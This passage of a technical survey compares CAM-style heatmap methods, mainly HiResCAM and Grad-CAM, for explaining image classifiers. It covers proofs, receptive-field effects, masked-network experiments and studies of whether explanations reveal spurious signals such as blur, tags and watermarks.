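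Draelos and Carin compare this kind of network to a regression. The convolutional layers turn the image into a list of numbers, and the dense layer computes a weighted sum of them, as in $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$ show how the formula works in general, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ show why it gave a particular result. HiResCAM is the map of those products.

A cell's contribution is the amount by which the score would fall if the values at that cell were zero in every feature map, which is exactly $H^c_{ij}$. The proof requires that the dense layer receives the feature maps in the formula directly. It applies to cells of the feature maps rather than pixels of the image, and to the heatmap before ReLU and rescaling.

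The result is useful for images with a systematic error. The weights are fixed after training, so if blur changes the feature maps by $\Delta A$, the heatmap changes by

$$\Delta H^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,\Delta A^k_{ij},\qquad \sum_{i,j}\Delta H^c_{ij}=\Delta s_c$$

When a cell in the unscaled heatmap changes, that cell's contribution to the score has changed, and these changes add up to the change in the score. If the heat moves from the fish to the man, a researcher can therefore conclude that the network's evidence moved between those cells, which a Grad-CAM heatmap of the same network would not justify.

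### Networks that end in pooling

With global average pooling, all cells of a feature map have the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing. Before ReLU, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both give the CAM, $M^c$, up to a constant factor:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{w^c_k}{Z}\,A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\,M^c_{ij}$$

For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin therefore recommend either CAM on a network that ends in global average pooling and one dense layer, or HiResCAM on a network whose convolutional layers are followed by a single dense layer.

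The equivalence depends on which layer the heatmap comes from. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolution and the pooling. The methods coincide for the feature maps after this ReLU but can differ for the raw output of the convolution.

Suppose, leaving the normalisation aside, that a convolution gives 4 in the upper left and −2 in the other three cells, and that the feature map has a weight of −1 for "Fish". ReLU turns the three negative values into zeros, so only the upper left affects the score, and it lowers the score for "Fish". The gradient at the convolution's output, before ReLU, is −0.25 in the upper left and zero elsewhere, with a mean of −0.0625. Grad-CAM multiplies this mean by −2 in the other three cells and gets 0.125 in each, whereas HiResCAM gives them zero. Grad-CAM therefore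 marks these three cells as evidence for "Fish" even though they do not affect the score.

In a network that ends in pooling, such as the standard Inception v3, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can be ruled out as a cause of heatmap drift only if the heatmap comes from the layer that feeds the pooling.

Using the gradient of the probability instead of the score, as in the formula that Zhang and colleagues print, does not break the agreement between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, but it does change the map they agree on. Cai shows that the heatmap before ReLU becomes a weighted sum of differences between classes. In a network with pooling, and apart from a constant factor, this sum is

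$$p_c\sum_{d\neq c}p_d\left(M^c_{ij}-M^d_{ij}\right)$$

where $d$ runs over the other classes. With only "Fish" and "Dog" to choose from, the heatmap for "Fish" is then a scaled version of the difference map between the two classes, and regions that support both labels equally disappear from it. The formula also has a practical weakness. When the network is almost certain, the probabilities $p_d$ are close to zero and so is the heatmap. Cai found this with a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, to which a ResNet gave a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1. The heatmap based on the probability failed to mark the animal, while the one based on the score marked it.

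### Tests on ordinary photographs

To measure the effect of averaging, Draelos and Carin took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced the pooling with a new convolutional layer of 512 feature maps and a single dense layer. They then trained both networks on 7,087 photographs from an augmented version of PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, using only labels for whole images. The test set had 1,449 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

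The L2 distance between a heatmap and the locations the network had used is the square root of their summed squared differences. Averaged within each class, the distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. For HiResCAM, it was 0 for every class on both networks.

HiResCAM's distances are zero by definition, because Draelos and Carin define the locations used as the products of weights and feature-map values, which is also the definition of HiResCAM for these networks. Grad-CAM's distances are an experimental result, because they depend on the weights learned in training. They would also have been close to zero if the dense layer had learned nearly equal weights across each feature map. It is hard to judge how serious a distance of 3.03 is, because it depends on the size and scale of the maps, but the differences between classes are clearer.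 Aeroplanes, birds and cats had distances above 2 on both networks, while bottles, chairs, sofas and potted plants stayed below 1.

Grad-CAM had the higher mean overlap with the outlined objects, which made it look like the better method, but its lead did not hold for every class. Draelos and Carin chose the most favourable threshold for each method, class and network. On the DenseNet, HiResCAM had the higher overlap for nine of the 20 classes, including birds (31.4% against 25.4%), while Grad-CAM did better on classes such as sofas (32.0% against 26.3%). Since HiResCAM is exact for these networks, its low overlap scores suggest that the networks partly used the background and other objects.

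Draelos and Carin also asked people to compare the heatmaps. For 250 randomly chosen image-class pairs, they showed the two ResNet heatmaps side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. Five people answered three questions about each pair: which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the labelled object. They could also answer "the same" to any question. In total, 42 workers gave 3,750 judgements.

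| Question | Classes where more answers favoured Grad-CAM | Classes where more answers favoured HiResCAM | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigger | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| smoother or rounder | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| more focused on the object | 18 | 2 | 0 |

For dogs, respondents judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%. This is expected from the formulas. In Grad-CAM, a feature map with a positive mean weight adds heat wherever it is active, including cells whose own weight is small or negative, so the highlight tends to spread over more of the object. People then see a heatmap that covers the dog well, even if the network used only its muzzle. These judgements measure plausibility, on which Grad-CAM did better despite being the less accurate method.

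The extra heat sometimes falls on the wrong object. Draelos and Carin showed examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it appear that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM version might reject a sound prediction. These are selected examples, so they show that the error can be this large but not how often this happens.

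In some applications, the methods produce nearly the same heatmaps. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), a study of networks that classify malware from images of its code, shows both heatmaps for two samples. They look very similar, and the researchers considered the differences negligible, so they used only Grad-CAM for their measurements. The methods should agree this closely wherever the gradients are nearly constant within each feature map.

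### Several dense layers

The proof does not cover networks such as VGG because they have several dense layers. In these networks, the gradient at a cell is the slope of the score at the current values, not a fixed weight, so it can misrepresent how larger changes would affect the score.

Suppose two cells, with values $a_1$ and $a_2$, feed two units in a hidden dense layer, and the score is the difference between the units:

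$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$$

For positive values, the score rises with the sum of the two cells until the sum reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. If both cells are 1, the score is 1 and a small change in either cell does not change it. Both gradients are zero, so the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps are blank. Yet the score would drop to 0 if both cells were zero, so the two cells together account for the whole score.

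Cai relates HiResCAM to the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory. A cell's Shapley value is the amount it raises the score when cells are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, whichever cell is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Cai proves that HiResCAM gives each cell its Shapley value if one replaces the part of the network after the feature maps with a linear approximation at the current values. With a single dense layer, that part is already linear, so the approximation is exact, which agrees with Draelos and Carin's result. With several layers, the approximation can fail, as it does here.

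Part of the guarantee holds for any ending. If a cell's value cannot affect the class score, its gradient is zero, so HiResCAM does not mark it. Grad-CAM may still mark it, because the weight it applies comes from the other cells of the feature map. With a deep ending, HiResCAM can still miss evidence or show the wrong amount of it.

Cai also partly defends averaging. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps preserve the layout of the image more dependably, so a heatmap that relies less on individual gradients may be more stable. His results on VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images slightly favoured Grad-CAM. When he dimmed each part of an image in proportion to how dark the heatmap was there, the network's confidence fell by an average of 22.7% with Grad-CAM and 25.1% with HiResCAM. When he dimmed the highlighted parts instead, it fell by 38.7% with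 Grad-CAM and 35.7% with HiResCAM.

Part of this advantage may be due to the size of the maps. The Grad-CAM maps were larger by Cai's measure of how much heat a map contains, at 30.1 against 27.9. A larger highlight preserves more of the picture in one test and removes more of it in the other, so it tends to score better on both, whether or not the extra area mattered to the network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found the opposite ranking in similar tests on two EfficientNets, which are compact convolutional networks. HiResCAM had the better mean score in all four comparisons, though on only 180 images from each of two collections. These measurements do not settle which method is more faithful for network endings without a proof.

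### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built networks that could not use a certain part of the image. Any heat in that part was therefore certain to be wrong, and they did not need to find out what the networks used.

They began with a theorem about a very small network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by ReLU, a step that keeps the largest value in each small block of cells (max pooling), and a single dense layer. All the dense weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so nothing in that half reaches the score. The network is untrained. Its filters and remaining weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean zero and width $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at every cell, including those in the lower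 half, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps, $h'$ and $w'$ are the height and width after max pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the image that the filters cover at this cell. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black. On average, Grad-CAM therefore marks any part of the image that is not black, even if that part cannot affect the class score.

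In the proof, the mean weight of each feature map is an average of random numbers, some of them zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. For given filters, the heat at a cell before ReLU is a sum of feature-map values multiplied by these mean weights, and it follows a bell curve around zero. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average heat becomes positive. In any one random network, an unseen cell that at least one filter responds to has an even chance of lighting up. The condition $V>20$ comes from a rough inequality in the last step of the proof. The exact expression before that step is positive for any number of filters.

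The same calculation applies to cells in the upper half. Two equally bright patches have the same expected heat whether or not the network can see them, so in this setting Grad-CAM's expected heat does not indicate which half the network uses. The expected heat is proportional to $\lVert m\rVert$, which grows with the patch's brightness. If a lighting error doubled every pixel value in an unseen patch, the patch's expected heat would double and the score would not change.

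Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the theorem's main limitation is that it applies to a network with random weights, which has not learned to classify images. They defend the use of random weights by citing research in which networks, under certain conditions, stay close to their initial weights during training. They also tested whether the effect occurs in a trained network.

The researchers modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps kept a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first dense layer. Each cell depends on a wide area of pixels, so the top five rows still draw on a large part of the image. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the class score. After training on ImageNet, the masked network's first choice was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with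 71.5% for the same design without the mask. The researchers attribute the small loss to objects usually being in the centre of ImageNet photographs.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures, one for each of 100 animal classes, with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX they joined the top of one validation photograph to the bottom of another. The seam is obvious in these pictures, so for STACK-GEN they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped the results to fit. They computed heatmaps for the class that the network predicted, using eight methods, and measured the heat in the unseen zone:

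$$\mu=100\times\frac{\lVert\text{heatmap in the unseen zone}\rVert}{\lVert\text{whole heatmap}\rVert}$$

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | $\mu$ on STACK-MIX | $\mu$ on STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | a separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | the score for the image seen through the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | the loss in score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
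| Grad-CAM | the mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | the mean gradient, with active cells counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | a mean of the positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | weights that maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | the main pattern in the feature maps, for no particular class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The double bars again stand for the square root of a sum of squares, so these figures are not percentages of the total heat. A uniform heatmap would score 49, since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the squared heat. Grad-CAM put less heat in the unseen zone than a uniform map would, but it should have put none there. Its scores varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX.

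Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, yet they did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. This suggests that the problem comes from giving each feature map a single weight, regardless of how the method computes it. If a feature map responds to fur and the network uses it only in the upper part of the image, any positive weight for the whole map also highlights the fur at the bottom.

Eigen-CAM, which marked the unseen zone more strongly than a uniform map would, ignores the class. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues confirmed this in another way, by randomizing the weights of a trained network's final classifying layer. The network could no longer classify anything, but the Eigen-CAM heatmaps from before and after the change had a correlation of 1.000. The correlation was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM.

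HiResCAM's zeros follow from its formula, as they did in Draelos and Carin's experiment. The masked cells do not affect the score, so their gradients are zero, even though this network has several dense layers. A zero is only a partial success, because a method that leaves out too much would also get one, and HiResCAM's enlarged maps were blank over 61% of the picture. The figures for the other methods are stronger evidence than the L2 distances on PASCAL VOC, because the unseen zone is a property of the network and does not depend on any heatmap formula.

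In the masked network, the heatmap can also drift without a change in evidence. Blurring or darkening only the bottom 54 rows would leave every class score unchanged. Grad-CAM's weights would also stay the same, since they depend only on what reaches the dense layers. But the feature maps in the lower rows would change, and so would the heatmap.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau published a shorter version, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, at the IJCAI conference in 2025. It repeats the theorem, the accuracies and the figures for all eight methods unchanged, but omits their earlier remarks about HiResCAM's large blank area and the theorem's restriction to one dense layer, both of which still apply.

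### Newer variants

Some recent methods improve the gradients but keep the averaging. *CF-CAM* (He, Pan and Yao, 2025) is designed to make heatmaps less sensitive to noise. It groups feature maps with similar patterns, discards those that fit no group, and smooths the gradients within each group. It then averages the smoothed gradients over the grid, so each remaining feature map again has a single weight. A softmax makes all the weights positive, so even a feature map that counts against the class adds heat wherever it is active. With only the feature map from the street-lamp example, the weight would be 1 and the heatmap would still peak at the lamp.

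Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues keep a separate weight for each cell. They arrange the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map, then use singular value decomposition to split it into spatial patterns, ordered by how much of the gradient each accounts for. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, builds the heatmap from the strongest one to three patterns. Keeping all of them would give HiResCAM, and replacing them with a single uniform pattern would give Grad-CAM.

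They tested the method on brain scans with outlined tumours, measuring how concentrated the heat was inside the outline. A uniform heatmap would score 1. Using only the last convolutional layer, SVD-Fusion CAM reached a median of 2.19, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. But this score again measures agreement with a human outline. The researchers acknowledge that keeping so few patterns discards most of the gradient and makes the heatmap follow the class score less closely. On a network with a single dense layer, HiResCAM reproduces the contributions exactly, so dropping patterns cannot make the heatmap more accurate.

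## From feature-map cells to causes in the image

HiResCAM is guaranteed to give the exact contribution of each feature-map cell to the class score, but people read heatmaps as describing pixels, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Every method in the CAM family maps cells to pixels by enlarging the grid of cells and laying it over the image. This assumes that each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it.

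*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that CAM relies on a crucial assumption that nothing guarantees, namely that each feature-map cell describes the part of the image around it. Segmentation networks learn from a label for every pixel, which pushes each cell to describe its own surroundings. But a classifier learns from only one label per image, so its cells may hold evidence from anywhere in their receptive fields.

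### How far a cell reaches

The pixels that can affect a cell form its receptive field. ResNet-50 takes a picture 224 by 224 pixels and halves its width and height five times, which leaves a grid of 7 by 7 cells. When the grid is enlarged to the size of the picture, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the picture.

The receptive field is much larger. A 3 by 3 filter covers one neighbour on each side. In the first layers these neighbours are a few pixels away, but on the 7 by 7 grid they are 32 pixels away, so each such filter widens the field by 64 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for the deeper ResNet-152. Half of 483 is more than the width of the picture, so in principle all 49 cells, even those in the corners, can depend on every pixel.

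The pixels in a receptive field do not all matter equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the rate at which the cell's value changes with it. For a simple case, take a single row of pixels and two layers with filters three pixels wide, all of whose weights are one. The cell depends on five pixels. The middle pixel can reach it by three routes, the pixels next to the middle by two and the outermost pixels by one, so the influences are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With more layers, this profile approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers with filters of width $k$, the width of the bell curve (its standard deviation) and the full width of the receptive field are

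$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n(k-1)+1$$

Twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the bell curve of influence has a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 15 pixels. Simulations with random weights and ReLU gave nearly the same shape. In practical networks, halving the grid's resolution widens the effective receptive field, while the shortcut connections in ResNets narrow it. In some deep networks, the effective field also grows during training.

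A cell thus mostly describes the area around its centre, which partly justifies the enlargement. But the bell curve need not match the cell's 32-pixel square, so *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) replaces the usual interpolation with a bell-shaped patch for each cell, the size of its effective receptive field. This better reflects the uncertainty about where the cell's evidence lies. It cannot show which pixels mattered in a particular image, because the patch always has the same shape, while a pixel's influence varies from image to image.

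Blur makes the location even less precise, because each pixel of a blurred image already mixes light from its surroundings. If the blur and a cell's effective field are both Gaussian, the squares of their widths add. With an effective field 40 pixels wide and a blur 32 pixels wide, the cell's effective field in the original scene would have a width of $\sqrt{40^2+32^2}$, or about 51 pixels.

### Visible pixels that can never light up

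A heatmap built from feature-map cells can leave out many pixels that affect the score, as the masked VGG network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows. HiResCAM's enlarged heatmap was blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture, but only the bottom 54 rows, or 24%, had no effect on the network's score. The heatmap can never highlight the 82 rows in between, even though they can affect the score.

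The figure of 54 comes from tracing the nine rows of cells that the dense layers ignore back to the image. At each 3 by 3 convolution, the cells that still count read one row further down, so the ignored zone loses a row. Each pooling step doubles it on the way back. For VGG's five grid sizes, from coarsest to finest, the zone shrinks as follows:

$$9\to6,\qquad 12\to9,\qquad 18\to15,\qquad 30\to28,\qquad 56\to54$$

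Suppose the eye of a fish lies at row 120 and raises the score. The eye can affect the score only through cells in the top five rows, so its heat appears above row 89, at least 32 pixels too high. HiResCAM attributes the score to the right cells, but the enlarged map marks the wrong part of the fish. The 82 rows are an upper limit on the problem, because pixels near row 170 lie at the outer edge of the receptive fields, where they should have little influence according to Luo and colleagues' results.

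### Changes outside the marked area

If a cell draws on distant pixels, then altering those pixels can move the heat. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, studied this in networks that compare each cell with patterns learned from training images, such as a type of wing. The user sees a box around the place that best matches the pattern. The box comes from a coarse grid of similarity values, enlarged in the same way as a CAM. If $R(x)$ is this grid for the image $x$, its misalignment is

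$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\lVert R(x)-R(\bar x)\rVert$$

where $\bar x$ runs over all versions of the image that differ from $x$ only outside the marked area. A value of zero would mean that the explanation depends on nothing beyond what it marks.

Nobody can test every possible change outside the box, so Sacha and colleagues used gradients to find small ones that weakened the match inside it. They then measured how far the box moved and how much the match dropped. In one of their examples, the best match lost 75% of its strength although no pixel in the box had changed. As a remedy, they pass each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the marked area hidden, and penalise any difference between the two grids.

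These changes are a worst case, and ordinary blur is not designed to exploit a network's weak points. But blur and colour casts alter an object's surroundings as well as the object. If a camera blurs only the background, the heatmap values on a sharp fish can still change. In networks like those of Brendel and Bethge, each cell depends on at most 33 by 33 pixels, which limits this effect.

### Causes without a location

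A finer grid would not help if the cause is spread evenly across the image. Suppose a network has learned to predict "Dusk" from an orange cast. The cast tints the whole image equally, so a faithful heatmap would be uniform.

The usual rescaling removes the cast from such a map. Suppose the cast adds 6 to every cell of a 7 by 7 CAM and a street lamp adds 1 to a single cell. The class score is the mean, 6.02, of which the lamp contributes 0.02, or 0.3%. Rescaling the values to the range from 0 to 1 turns the 48 cells with a value of 6 into 0 and the lamp's cell into 1, so the heatmap marks only the lamp. Dividing by the peak without subtracting the minimum would leave the other cells at 0.86, and the map would correctly look almost flat.

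Even without this error, a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a blurred fish, the network may have used the fish's outline, its colour or the blur itself.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal that a network relies on a spurious signal. The three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog. To create the spurious signal in each task, they added a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a Gaussian blur of the background to the training images of one class.

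They then checked that the network had learned to use the signal. For a signal that accompanies class $j$, the spurious score of a network $f$ is

$$P\big(f(x\text{ with signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

The score is the share of images that switch to a class when someone adds the signal, counting only images the network first put in another class. If adding the tag changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 such X-rays, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

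They compared heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two pictures look. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Three measures use this scale:

| Measure | Compares the heatmap of | With | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection (K-SSD) | a spurious network, signal present | a map that marks only the signal | high |
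| Cause-for-Concern (CCM) | a spurious network, signal absent | a normal network's heatmap, signal absent | low |
| False Alarm (FAM) | a normal network, signal present | a spurious network's heatmap, signal present | low |

CCM covers the case of an engineer who does not know about the signal and looks only at images without it. If the two networks' heatmaps look the same on those images, they give her no reason to be suspicious.

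The four heatmap methods work directly on pixels, so their failures cannot come from a coarse grid. The simplest takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four methods.

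| Measure | Task | Tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | hand | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| K-SSD | knee | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 |
| K-SSD | dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 |
| CCM | hand | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| CCM | knee | 0.32–0.66 | 0.22–0.67 |
| CCM | dogs | 0.39–0.64 | 0.33–0.71 |
| FAM | hand | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| FAM | knee | 0.45–0.69 | 0.33–0.58 |
| FAM | dogs | 0.59–0.73 | 0.47–0.73 |

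When the tag was present and the network relied on it, the heatmaps mostly marked the tag. For blur, the heatmaps looked little like the correct map. For every method and task, the heatmap of a network that relied on blur looked more like a normal network's heatmap than like the map of the blur.

The methods also raised false alarms. When a normal network received an image with the tag, the similarity between its heatmap and a map of the tag alone ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, although the network did not rely on the tag. Guided Backpropagation had the best K-SSD scores for the tag but was also the most prone to false alarms.

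The blur figures need some caution because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison as K-SSD on the hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference. Its conclusions match the lower figures. The correct map for blur also assumes that the network uses the whole blurred background. But a network could detect the blur only at the edge of the hand, where sharp and blurred areas meet, and a heatmap that faithfully showed this would score poorly.

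On the other hand, this blur was easier to locate than most systematic errors because it left the object sharp, so a heatmap could at least have marked the background. Blur that covers the whole picture leaves no unaffected region to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that don't produce heatmaps. Concept activation (TCAV) measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. For a test image with the signal, a spurious network's top-ranked training images contained the signal more often, even when the signal was blur. But the user first has to choose such a test image.

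### What people noticed

In the same study, 200 people judged networks that recognised dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the network's predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for use. Adebayo and colleagues warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

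| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Heatmaps made people less confident in it but did not lead them to reject it. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential images gave the normal network the same rating.

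### Artefacts in a known region

Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study with similar results, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). In it, Zhou, Booth and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species and altered only the photographs with one of the labels. The birds then carried no information about the label, so a network could be accurate only by using this artefact.

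Several of their alterations imitate camera errors, but each is confined to a known region. They blurred the outer part of the picture, dimmed its centre, shifted the hue in a vertical stripe, added noise to a stripe or printed a watermark. If $R$ is the region and $s_i$ the heatmap's value at pixel $i$, the share of heat in the right place is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate on test images, and for these the share of heat in the region should have been close to 100%. None of the five heatmap methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for pixels. It put 69% of its heat in the region on average, but a random heatmap would have put 40% there because the region covered 40% of the picture. SHAP therefore closed only about half the gap between a random heatmap and a perfect one.

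Grad-CAM was among the five methods. The network was a ResNet-34, which ends in a pooling layer, so averaging the gradients cannot have caused Grad-CAM's errors. Wide receptive fields are a plausible cause, since a feature-map cell over the sharp centre of the image can respond to blur further out.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues also varied the strength of each artefact, for example with blur widths from 2 to 10 pixels. SHAP marked stronger watermarks more reliably than weaker ones, but no other combination of method and artefact showed this pattern. In those other combinations, the share of heat in the artefact's region also did not rise reliably as a network learned to use the artefact. The methods often marked a watermark when it was present but not the place where it was missing, although its absence was just as informative. This matters for blur because a network may recognise it by the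 lack of sharp edges.

They recommend testing the chosen explanation method before applying it to a real network, by training a network that must use a known artefact and checking that the method marks it. For someone who studies blurred images, the obvious artefact to test with is blur.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues that explanations contain more information about spurious signals than those measures show. They first tested the measures on artificial heatmaps. Ideal heatmaps, which marked exactly what each network used, had a K-SSD of 1.000 and a CCM of 0.991. Heatmaps of pure noise had a K-SSD of 0.965 and a CCM of 0.996, so the measures hardly distinguished a perfect method from a useless one in this test.

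Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second network. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks and computed explanations for all of them. They then trained a classifier, the second network, on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% is chance, meaning the classifier could not use the explanations to tell the two kinds apart. The ideal heatmaps scored 82% and the random ones 51%.

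The three signals in their experiments were a small square, a stripe and noise, which has no location because it was added to every pixel. The task was to recognise shapes in two collections of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients.

| Signal | Heatmap score, dSprites | Heatmap score, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| square | 80% | 100% |
| stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
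| noise on every pixel | 72% | 98.7% |

Heatmaps can therefore carry information about an image-wide signal. On 3dshapes, the classifier was right 98% of the time even for noise-free images from classes unrelated to the noise. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in such heatmaps that a person could use to reach the same answer.

This does not contradict the blinded study, because Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the heatmap contains the information, while Adebayo and colleagues measured whether people could use it. The classifier had learned from heatmaps of 70 networks known to rely on the same signal, an advantage that an engineer with an unfamiliar network lacks. The signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody told the classifier what to look for. Simple shapes are also very different from photographs, and the large difference between the two collections suggests that the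 scores would not carry over directly.

### Brightness and scanners

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested an image-wide signal without having to locate it. They separated each image into hue, lightness and saturation, and measured the share of total importance an explanation assigned to lightness. The networks had to distinguish animals from vehicles. In one training set, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. In a second set, the same changes were unrelated to the class, and a third had no changes.

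The networks trained on the first set relied on lightness. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored 97 on similar images but only 64 when lightness no longer matched the class. But with four of the five explanation methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on the test image. It rose for bright images and fell for dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. Integrated Gradients, one of the four, multiplies its result by the pixel's difference from a reference such as black, so the pixel's brightness directly affects the explanation.

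Unlike the other four methods, Deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness in both dark and bright images, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness. A method that reflects what the network uses should do this, so the experiment does not show that every explanation merely follows brightness. The experiment included no method from the CAM family.

Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in how much importance the marked area received. At most 3% depended on whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training. They conclude that explanations mostly reflect eye-catching features of the image.

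Some of this importance may still be faithful to the model. Even the networks trained without watermarks scored 90 on clean pictures but 85 on pictures where most dogs and few cats had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output. A heatmap that marks the watermark could therefore explain the prediction correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know what the network learned. The same applies to blur that first appears after training.

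Scanner differences are a practical example of an image-wide signal. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on scanner type. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that fine detail in pixel-level heatmaps of tissue can reflect the texture of a particular scanner or stain, and advises checking that the maps remain stable across hospitals. Stable maps would not rule out reliance on the scanner, since a heatmap can look normal while the network uses an image-wide signal.

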